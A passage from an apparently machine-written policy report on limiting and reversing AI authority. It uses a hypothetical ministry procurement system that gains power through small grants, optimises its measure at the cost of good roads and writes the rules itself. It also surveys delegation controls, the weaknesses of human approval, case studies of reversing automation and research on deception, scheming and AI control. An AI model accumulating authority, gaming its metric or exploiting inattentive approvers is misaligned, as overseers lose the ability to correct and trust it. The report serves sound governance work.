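| Money | Award contracts of up to €50,000 each and €10 million a year in total | Let it award contracts of any size |
| Time | Authority ends on 31 December unless the minister renews it | Set no end date |
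| Reach | Work in 80 of the 100 districts and set no standards for suppliers' software | Let its data format bind every supplier |
| Further delegation | Pass no work to other AI systems | Made no rule about this |
| Its own mandate | Propose changes to its measure and limits, but never adopt them | Let it write the rules that decided what a good bid was |

The last limit should be the strictest, because a system that can change its own mandate can remove the other five.

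A limit that addresses one problem can also make another worse. A €1 million resurfacing job is over the €50,000 cap, but 20 patching jobs at €50,000 each are not, so the cap would give the system another reason to favour patching. The annual total wouldn't prevent this, but it would limit the damage.

Limits can also weaken gradually. If the ministry raises the cap by 10% every quarter, no single increase looks large, but after five years the cap is 6.7 times as high.

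### Levels of independence

Developers can also decide how much a system does without its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
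| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can press an emergency off switch |

A developer can design even a very capable agent to work at level 1. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. A certificate would cover only one set of tools and one environment, so the developer would have to renew it if either changed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels to rate the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves.

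The ministry's system began at about level 4, because a civil servant signed every contract, and reached level 5 when it awarded them all itself. Renewing a certificate might have made somebody review the system before it started writing templates. But the levels measure how independent an agent is, not how much depends on it. An agent that can only use a calculator may safely run all day unsupervised, whereas a level 4 agent could rewrite a country's procurement rules if somebody signed them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval.

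Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that no one should build agents with the highest level of autonomy, meaning those that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They compared the benefits and risks of agents for 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and concluded that risks grow as people cede control and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset them. Supporters of full autonomy hope it could compensate for human error and help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system that could do these things.

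Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports the case for independent evidence at least as much as the case for human control, because they had another system to consult. An official who sees only the procurement system's score has nothing to compare it with.

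*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) would ban systems that can develop their own objectives. The ministry's system would probably have been legal under both bans, because it kept the objective officials had given it and gained power by writing rules for people rather than code for itself.

### Credentials for agents

A written instruction to an AI system is a weak limit, because the system may misread or ignore it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing limits outside the system. The proposal extends the technology that lets someone give an app access to their online calendar without sharing a password. The user signs a digital token that names the agent, lists what it may do and states when its authority ends. Any service the agent contacts can check the token and refuse a request that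 goes beyond it.

A token can limit which tasks an AI may do, such as drafting a financial report, or which resources it may use, such as files and bank accounts. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because a computer can enforce them exactly. Users could still describe what they want in ordinary language. An AI model would translate the description into precise rules, which the user would check before they took effect.

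The ministry's token could have let the system read bids and save rankings, but not open the templates folder. Because the token would have restricted only the system, an official with full access could still have asked the system for a better template and copied the answer into the folder.

Tokens that expire are useful because authority returns to people even if nobody acts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) combines an automatic end date with a way for the owner to withdraw authority earlier. But withdrawing permission doesn't undo what the agent has already started. Zhou and Zhang note that a queued message or a second agent may remain active after the original approval has lapsed. The ministry would also still be bound by contracts its system had already signed.

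### Chains of agents

Limits are harder to enforce when agents pass work to other agents. If each agent may delegate to three others, a single agent's task can involve 120 more agents within four steps. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the most widely used standard for such permissions assumes that a person consents at the time and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. There is no standard format for recording a longer chain of delegation.

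*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) sets out rules for these chains. An agent that delegates part of its task may pass on only the permissions needed for that part. It also needs separate permission to grant permissions, since an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging who else can be trusted with it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a maximum chain length and requires several people to approve some grants of permission.

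Responsibility also has to carry through when agents delegate work to other agents. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A can't easily supervise C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and sign a report, and that A check how well B does this. At certain points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. It is unclear what liability would mean for an agent with no money of its own, so the rule probably needs a company or an insurer behind every agent.

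They would also give more freedom to agents with a good record, while new or unreliable agents would face spending caps and compulsory supervision. This is sensible as long as the record measures the right thing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The ministry's completion rate had the same weakness, and the minister extended the system's authority based on that rate.

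### Where a system works and what it can reach

In a report on loss of control for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also focus on limits that don't depend on knowing an AI system's goals. Because researchers disagree about which abilities would make a system dangerous and at what level, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling three things outside the system. The deployment context is the job a system does and where it does it. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are what it may do with them. For example, a system might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not publish them.

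They propose that, for each affordance, the organisation ask whether the task requires it, list everything it makes possible and then restrict it through permissions. At the ministry, access to the template folder might have seemed necessary for correcting the layout, but a list of everything that access made possible would have included changing the road standards.

Stix and colleagues want the most caution in critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Public procurement isn't among their examples, and they leave human disempowerment out of the report because it is so uncertain. They consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, but they count misalignment as a malfunction. It is debatable whether the procurement system malfunctioned, since it pursued the measure it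 was given but not the good roads the ministry wanted, but the limits they recommend would have helped either way.

### What the law and company rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, disregard its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include hiring and access to public benefits.

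Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Neither article would have constrained the ministry much. Public procurement isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, and Article 22 protects individuals, while most bidders for road contracts are companies. Drivers are individuals, but the choice of which firm repairs a road isn't really a decision about them.

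AI companies have also written rules for the models themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the text the company uses to train Claude. Under this text, when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because its own values may be flawed. Claude should also be willing to refuse power that it shouldn't have. That could matter more in the open case, where people are offering the power, but it relies on the model to recognise an offer it should refuse, and the model might not recognise one made through a series of small, lawful requests from a ministry.

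Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A procurement system that followed the code would leave a tender unfinished if completing it required breaking a spending cap. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

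These company rules restrict the AI but don't stop its users from becoming dependent on it. For example, if a ministry can't buy ambulances without a model, the model's willingness to be shut down is little help.

| Rule or design | Whom or what it binds | Does it limit total authority across many small grants? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that build high-risk systems | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make decisions about individuals | No |
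| Anthropic's constitution | Claude, through training | Only if Claude recognises the pattern |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's models, once it is in use | No |
| Autonomy certificates | One agent and its developer | No |
| Delegation tokens | One agent, with services enforcing the limits | Only within each token |
| Rules for chains of agents | Every agent in the chain | In principle, within one organisation |
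| Limits on context, affordances and permissions | The organisation that uses the system | Partly, through checks for failures that spread between systems |

The last column is the weakest part of the approach. If 200 town councils each let the same system award contracts worth €1 million a year, no council has given away much, but one system controls €200 million a year. Tomašev and colleagues come closest to addressing this. They want organisations to write their permission rules as code, so they can check whether the combined effect of many permissions stays within a safe limit. But no council can run that check on the other 199. A national government could keep a register of decisions that public bodies have delegated to AI and cap the share of spending that any one system awards. Unlike most existing rules, the cap would bind the people who grant authority.

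### Why human approval is often a weak limit

Many of these rules and designs rely on a person to approve or reject the AI's actions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of the three approaches.

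An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody sign them, although European regulators have said that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement. Giving people discretion to overrule an algorithm often fails because they are bad at telling when it is wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. US judges do overrule algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output are supposed to make oversight meaningful, but they sometimes led people to trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

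Green cites a study that points the other way, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their algorithm's errors. Most of the evidence also concerns predictions about individual people, and officials may be better at judging a tender than at predicting a crime.

Later experiments suggest that the size of the problem depends on the circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that neither group followed incorrect AI advice more than 9% of the time. But the experiment couldn't test whether people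 notice a problem that the AI never mentions. An official at the ministry would have needed to notice the resurfacing jobs missing from the list.

Lack of time makes approval weaker still. An official who has to approve 5,000 contracts a year over 250 working days must approve 20 a day, which leaves 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day with no breaks. When an agent takes thousands of small steps, a person cannot approve every action, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Asking for approval more often can also backfire. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without reading the request, and many users of coding agents already approve everything in advance. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could exploit inattentive users to gain more independence.

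Approval can even do harm by making a bad system seem acceptable. Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding people to a chain just to absorb the blame. At the ministry, the official who signed the contracts could have ended up responsible for a measure that the minister had chosen.

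Governments need not remove the human approver, but they can make approval more useful by reserving it for a few important decisions and giving the approver enough time and some independent information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends having people monitor routine work and individually approve decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The ministry has more reason to require a signature for a template change than for a €5,000 repair, because the template affects every later contract.

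Green would also move the main decision to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review the case and approve it through a democratic process. The ministry could have tested its oversight by mixing 20 deliberately bad templates in with good ones and counting how many its officials rejected. If they had caught only five, their signatures would have been a poor reason to let the system write templates. But voters can also approve a bad measure, as they would have if the ministry had asked them while prices were falling.

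### Keeping limits in place

Limits cost money, because a system that is allowed to do less is less useful. Stix and colleagues expect organisations to start carefully, then grant more permissions as systems improve and competitors move ahead. Eventually society would reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. People could bring this about through their own choices alone. Given the economic and strategic pressures, Stix and colleagues find it implausible that society will avoid this state, and they regard the limits they propose mainly as protection for the near future.

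Rules that bind every competitor reduce this pressure. Tomašev and colleagues call for safety floors, which are checks that nobody may skip for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions. If the authorities enforce the rule, a company gains no advantage by dropping the check. If skipping it saves a company €100,000 a year and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine must be more than €1 million for breaking the rule to lose money on average.

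Rival countries have no common inspector, so they need a way to check on each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of a US–Soviet nuclear treaty that banned one of two missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for harmful tendencies in an AI system.

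An AI system's authority may be easier to verify than its goals. An inspector can find out whether a system has the password to a bank account without understanding its internal activity. But countries would be unlikely to let each other inspect their military networks, and even complete access would show only who had signed a decision, not how long they had thought about it.

The ministry has no competitor, but it faces pressure from lower prices and the next election. The ministry could make limits harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by letting any senior official reduce the system's authority but requiring a vote in parliament to extend it. It could also publish the total value of the contracts the system awards, so that parliament sees the total as well as the latest small increase.

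An end date on the system's authority would also help, but only if the minister could realistically refuse to renew it. If nobody at the ministry can run a tender when the authority expires on 31 December, the minister will renew it, whatever condition the roads are in.

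## Case reports: taking decisions back from automated systems

The best-documented reversals of automation show what an institution needs to take back decisions it has given to a machine, though none involves a misaligned advanced AI and most involve no AI at all. For each case, it helps to ask who noticed the problem, who had the power to stop the system, what people could use instead, how long the reversal took and what it cost.

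### Voting machines in the Netherlands and Germany

In March 2006, 97.7% of Dutch municipalities used voting machines. Officials liked them because they counted quickly and needed fewer polling stations. But the machines stored votes only in their own memory, so a recount printed the same result again. Freedom-of-information requests for the source code failed because the code belonged to the manufacturer.

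*Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes how outsiders exposed the problem. A pressure group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers got hold of some machines made by Nedap, the main supplier, and took them apart. In October 2006, seven weeks before a general election, it showed on national television that anyone who swapped the program chips could make a machine miscount without leaving a trace. It also showed that an eavesdropper could pick up radio signals from the display, which threatened the secrecy of the vote.

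The responsible minister had the power to act and used it, partly under threat of legal action. The minister had new chips and seals put on the Nedap machines and asked the intelligence agency to look into the radio signals. The agency found that touch-screen machines from another supplier, Sdu, leaked much more. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which affected about 10% of voters. Some districts borrowed spare Nedap machines and others used paper.

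The government took longer to abandon the remaining machines. A court decertified the Nedap machines in October 2007, and Nedap's appeals failed, according to *Netherlands* (2013), a case study by NDI, a US organisation that supports elections abroad. An official commission, which included Jacobs, had proposed machines that would print a paper ballot for voters to check, but a prototype shielded against eavesdropping weighed almost 100 kg. In May 2008, about 19 months after the broadcast, the government settled on paper ballots counted by hand.

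The Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007) gives some idea of the cost. A Nedap machine cost about €5,000, so one for each of the country's roughly 9,000 polling stations would have cost €45 million. The hardware for the commission's own proposal would have cost about €61 million, excluding shielding and custom software. Paper was cheap to buy, but it needed more staff and more polling stations, and counting by hand was slow and error-prone. The Netherlands could manage this because it holds about one election a year.

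In Germany, about two million people used Nedap voting machines in the 2005 general election. Two citizens complained to parliament and, when it rejected their complaints, went to the constitutional court. Three and a half years after the election, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2009) ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. Official testing couldn't replace that check, and publishing the source code wouldn't have been enough, because only specialists could assess it. Returning to paper was easy because most of the country had never stopped using it.

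The court found no sign that the machines had miscounted, so it let the election result stand. It ruled against the machines because voters could not have detected a miscount, and that argument would also apply to a machine that always reported truthfully.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. The averaging would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they would seem to have claimed too much. They would then have to explain the discrepancy or repay the money.

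The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes advice from government lawyers in 2014, before the scheme began, that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. An internal analysis that year found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. In March 2017 a tribunal concluded that the averaging was unlawful, but the department responsible continued it without appealing the decision.

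Ministers and senior officials could have ended the scheme at any time. Instead, officials withheld the 2014 advice when the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, first asked for it, and later gave a false account of how they had dealt with that advice. The head of the department also decided not to accept a critical report that the department had commissioned from consultants. People deceived the Ombudsman to protect the software, which itself concealed nothing, so testing the software for honesty would not have revealed the deception.

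The fallback was unusually easy because staff already knew how to assess debts individually. The department had also hired large numbers of temporary workers because the scheme's online system had failed. It could even have just stopped sending demands, since nobody depended on receiving them. But the scheme continued for almost three years after its faults had become obvious. The government gave in only after two court challenges, one of them started by a university student with help from legal aid. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019 and cancelled the existing ones in 2020.

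The delay was expensive. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the latest settlement, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier one. The government had expected the scheme to save money, but even before the new settlement, Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* put its net cost to the government at A$565 million.

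### Horizon

The UK Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, soon noticed shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office held them liable for the missing money and prosecuted many of them itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

The Post Office could have stopped its prosecutions at any time, or required evidence other than Horizon's figures. But it insisted that the system was reliable, and subpostmasters couldn't see enough of the underlying data to prove otherwise. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published some of their stories in 2009. In 2019, after 555 subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned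 hundreds more.

By mid-2025, compensation had passed £1 billion, which doesn't count the years people spent in prison or in debt. The courts could take back the decision about who was a thief, but thousands of branches still needed Horizon to keep their accounts because its replacement was running late.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, started using new trading software, which a technician had forgotten to copy to one of its eight servers. The new orders triggered obsolete code on that server, which kept buying and selling because it didn't register that the orders had already gone through. The firm made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

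A 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, explains why nobody stopped it sooner. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff didn't act on them. The firm also had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers fail in the same way.

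The fallback required no special skill, since Knight only had to stop sending orders. But Knight still needed a rescue of about $400 million from its investors, and it merged with a rival the following year.

### Klarna and Waymo

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. Management could make this decision alone, and customer service workers are fairly easy to find. Klarna didn't publish the cost of this decision. It reversed only part of the change, keeping the AI assistant for most conversations.

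Waymo's withdrawal from freeways was partial too. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo, but these evidently hadn't solved the problem. Waymo then voluntarily suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

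Other people on the road could see what the cars did. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, mentions a widely shared video of a car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The California DMV could act quickly because Waymo needs a DMV permit to operate. Waymo's cars can still use city streets, and passengers in a hurry can take a taxi with a human driver. Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The company will lose some revenue, but nobody has published an estimate.

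The DMV stepped in because Waymo's cars had a specific, repeated fault near road workers, even though they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

### Five conditions for reversal capacity

The cases suggest that an institution can take a decision back from an automated system if it can bear the cost and has information that doesn't come from the system or its defenders, a named authority that can stop the system, staff who can resume the work, and records it can move elsewhere.

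| Case | Independent information | Authority to stop it | Staff to resume the work | Movable records | Bearable cost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, from activists | Minister and courts | Yes | Few needed | Yes | 19 months from the broadcast |
| Germany | None about errors | Constitutional court | Yes | Few needed | Yes | 3.5 years from the election |
| Robodebt | Yes, but officials suppressed some of it | Ministers, who refused until people sued | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 3 years after the faults were obvious |
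| Horizon | Very little | Post Office, which refused; then courts and Parliament | Not for the accounts | No | Yes for convictions, doubtful for the accounts | 10 years from press reports to the High Court ruling |
| Knight Capital | Yes, but staff ignored it | Nobody clearly responsible | Not needed | Not needed | Barely | 45 minutes |
| Klarna | Yes, from customers | Chief executive | Yes, by hiring | Yes | Yes | About 15 months |
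| Waymo | Yes, from other road users | DMV | Yes, human drivers | Not needed | Yes | 6 months from the May incidents |

The entries for records and cost are partly judgements, because few of the sources discuss them directly.

Robodebt fits the conditions least well. The government had nearly everything it needed to stop the scheme, including trained staff and a warning from its own lawyers, but carried on for years. The people with the authority to stop it would have been embarrassed by doing so. Somebody outside the organisation that runs the system therefore also needs that authority. Courts played this part in the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and the UK, and a regulator did so in California. At the invented ministry of public works, the minister who had given the procurement system its authority would have been a poor choice as the only person able to withdraw it, and the eventual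 reversal was easier to imagine under a new minister.

Germany is an exception because it withdrew its voting machines without any evidence that they had failed. It had a rule that people must be able to check an election, and the court could enforce the rule without waiting for a mistake. A similar rule for procurement could require that an ordinary engineer be able to trace a road contract to the reasons for it. Such rules are useful where independent information is hard to get because, under them, a lack of such information is grounds for withdrawing a system.

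Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended something similar for all automated government decisions. It wanted people to have a clear way to get a decision reviewed, and departments to publish the rules their software follows so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested giving a public body the power to audit these systems. Publishing the measure wasn't enough at the ministry, but an auditor required to inspect the roads might have helped.

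Staff and records mattered less in these cases than one might expect, because several of the systems did work that could stop. Nobody had to take over making Knight's faulty trades or issuing Robodebt's false debts. Horizon's accounting had to continue, and Horizon is the one that stayed in use. Some of the ministry's purchases, such as ambulances, can't wait either, so it would need staff and usable tender files straight away.

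The conditions can also conflict. The Dutch minister could act within weeks partly because some districts had spare Nedap machines, but those machines also had serious faults. Knight's engineers made things worse by removing the new software, because the old code underneath was dangerous. A fallback that nobody has tested recently may be no safer than the system it replaces, and the risk is greater if the staff who resume the work are out of practice.

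### How typical these cases are

Local governments that hand public services, such as rubbish collection, to private contractors provide better evidence of how often organisations take work back than famous reversals do. The US researchers Mildred Warner and Amir Hefetz linked successive national surveys of these governments to see which services changed hands. In each of the five-year periods they studied between 1992 and 2007, roughly a tenth to a fifth of services came back in-house. From 1997 to 2002, more services came back than went out to new contractors.

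The managers mostly had practical reasons, most often poor quality, followed by too little savings from contracting out. Warner's later work with Austin Aldag also found that local governments bring services back more for pragmatic than political reasons. Reversal is therefore a normal part of management in at least one field, and usually happens without a scandal, a court case or a public inquiry.

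This is encouraging, but the comparison with AI is weak in two ways. A council that ends a rubbish contract can hire the contractor's drivers, but a ministry that gives up an AI system gains no experienced staff. Ministries may also have fewer reasons to go back. If an AI system is cheaper than officials and its work looks better, the two most common complaints about contractors won't apply to it.

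Selection bias makes the case reports look more hopeful than they should. A successful reversal produces court rulings, press releases and commission reports. An organisation that would like to go back but can't will usually just carry on, and may not admit that it ever considered going back. Suppose 100 organisations want to reverse an automated decision and 30 manage it. If 20 of those 30 leave a public record, but only 7 of the 70 failures do, someone who reads all 27 reports will see a success rate of 74%. The true rate is 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

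Some bias also runs the other way. Inquiries investigate disasters, so long and painful reversals such as Robodebt get hundreds of pages, while a council that quietly switches off bad software gets none. This bias hides organisations that were never in much trouble, so it doesn't neatly cancel out the first, which hides organisations that are stuck. To correct for both, researchers would have to choose a sample of automated systems when they are introduced and follow them all, asking every year whether each organisation could still do without its system. The surveys of local governments come close to this for contractors. AI systems used by public bodies would be a good place to start, especially if governments kept a register of them.

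### When the machine is better than the fallback

In most of these cases, the fallback was about as good as the machine at what people cared about. Dutch voters got slower results but could trust them more, and Klarna's customers preferred having the option to talk to a person. But capable AI might make reversal harder, without resisting it, by being much better than the people who would replace it.

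Suppose 2% of the contracts awarded by the ministry's system appear to go badly wrong, compared with 6% when officials award them. An audit then finds that the system favours a few large suppliers for no good reason, and that its true failure rate is 4%. With 5,000 contracts a year, returning the decisions to officials would mean 300 failures instead of 200. An honest minister with the authority, staff and records to do this might still keep a system that everyone now knew was misaligned.

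The problem gets worse if the officials lose practice over time. If their failure rate rises to 10%, the system could become five times as bad as it first seemed before going back to the officials would reduce failures. All these figures are invented, but the argument assumes only that people compare the system with the available alternative, and that the alternative gets worse while nobody uses it.

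A ministry rarely has to choose between its current system and officials working alone. It could buy a different AI system, retrain the one it has, or take back only the templates and let the system keep ranking bids. Waymo and Klarna both withdrew from part of the work. Capable AI could also make reversal easier by converting records to another format or training new officials. These options make a particular fault easier to correct, but they don't help much if every available system has the same fault or if the ministry wants to stop depending on AI altogether.

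Another answer is to consider more than failure rates. The German court accepted that machines could prevent some mistakes in marking and counting ballots, but held that this didn't justify giving up the public's ability to check the result. A society could decide in the same way that some decisions must stay reversible even if the fallback performs worse. It would then have to keep accepting the extra failures, 100 more bad contracts a year in the example, even as the gap grows. Voters agreed to slower election nights for this reason, but nobody has yet asked them to accept more missed cancers or road deaths.

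## How research effort is divided, and how it should move

The ministry could use research on how institutions take decisions back from AI, but AI safety researchers have published very little of it. They have also published less about deception than its prominence suggests. Most technical safety research is about understanding, training or attacking models, and much of it would be useful whether or not models are deceptive.

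### What researchers publish

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts about 800 papers and posts, nearly all from the year to November 2025, into research agendas. Of these, 45 (about 6%) are on lie detectors, deception, scheming, hidden messages and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). The share rises to 13% if we include work on monitoring models' reasoning, controlling models that may be hostile, measuring what models know about their own situation, and extracting beliefs that their answers don't reveal.

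Work on open delegation is harder to find. The closest agenda, "Aligning what?", includes AI-assisted institutions and economies and has 13 outputs, or less than 2%. It belongs to a larger group on aligning many AI systems with many people, which has 62 outputs, but several of the group's agendas have little to do with delegation.

Deception therefore gets 42% of the work on these two subjects if one compares 45 outputs with 62, or 89% if one compares 104 with 13. Both figures are uncertain. According to the review's *Methodology*, the same work can appear under several agendas, and the review leaves out policy and resilience, where one would expect to find much of the research on delegation. A reader also complained that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of three listed outputs.

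Deception's share looks lower in conference papers. Another count used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model labeled 2,328 as AI safety and gave each a single topic. Scheming and deception had 34 papers. Adding those on monitoring, control and models deliberately trained to misbehave brings the total to 101, or 4% of the safety papers. Interpretability had 657, and policy and governance had 26. But much safety research appears only in reports and blog posts, which this count misses.

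Counts even differ on how the field is changing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. In the conference count, robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The small number of papers in the early years may partly explain the difference. The 2020 percentages are consistent with 19 and 6 papers out of 34.

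Research on deskilling is almost absent from leading AI conferences. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 conference papers from 2025 for keywords. They found ten on threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, and much of the research on deskilling in pilots and doctors appears in journals they didn't search. AI researchers could use that research, but they aren't producing much of their own.

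Headcounts don't clearly show how research effort is divided either. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others, such as policy researchers and campaigners. It assigns each organisation to one category, so it classes all 40 people it counts at Anthropic as working on interpretability. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 people work in one area alone, improving models by adjusting their outputs, because it includes the AI companies' ordinary training teams.

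### What funders and official reports ask for

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in 2025 for work in 21 areas. Roughly seven of these concern models that hide something or trick their overseers, including four of the eight areas that Open Philanthropy most wanted to support. None of the 21 concerns what happens to an institution that relies on AI. Open Philanthropy explains that it was especially interested in AI systems that accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and acknowledges a bias towards subjects that its grant evaluators know.

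Governance has separate funding. The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invites governance projects that reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* is for technical research, with some grants of $5 million or more. None of these calls divides its budget between hidden and open dangers, so they don't show how much money goes to each.

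Technical and institutional work sometimes overlap. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first grants from a £27 million programme, chosen from more than 800 applications. One grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study incentives and want to design institutions and "rules of the game" for AI systems in use, which is close to what the ministry needed.

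The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under the heading of malfunctions, but lists weaker critical thinking and excessive trust in AI under systemic risks to human autonomy. The ministry's case belongs under both headings, because people lost control of procurement by relying on a system that worked as instructed. Researchers who specialise in only one of these areas could easily overlook it.

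Official priorities have moved a little. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, divided technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Societal resilience was the last subsection of the control section, and policy research was out of scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made resilience a fourth main area because growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention isn't enough.

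Most of the new area concerns monitoring, responding to incidents and identifying AI agents, rather than keeping people able to work without AI. The 2026 document also calls for evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test, and for ways to verify oversight that companies have handed to AI. Such verification would help even if every system were honest.

### Which scenarios researchers expect

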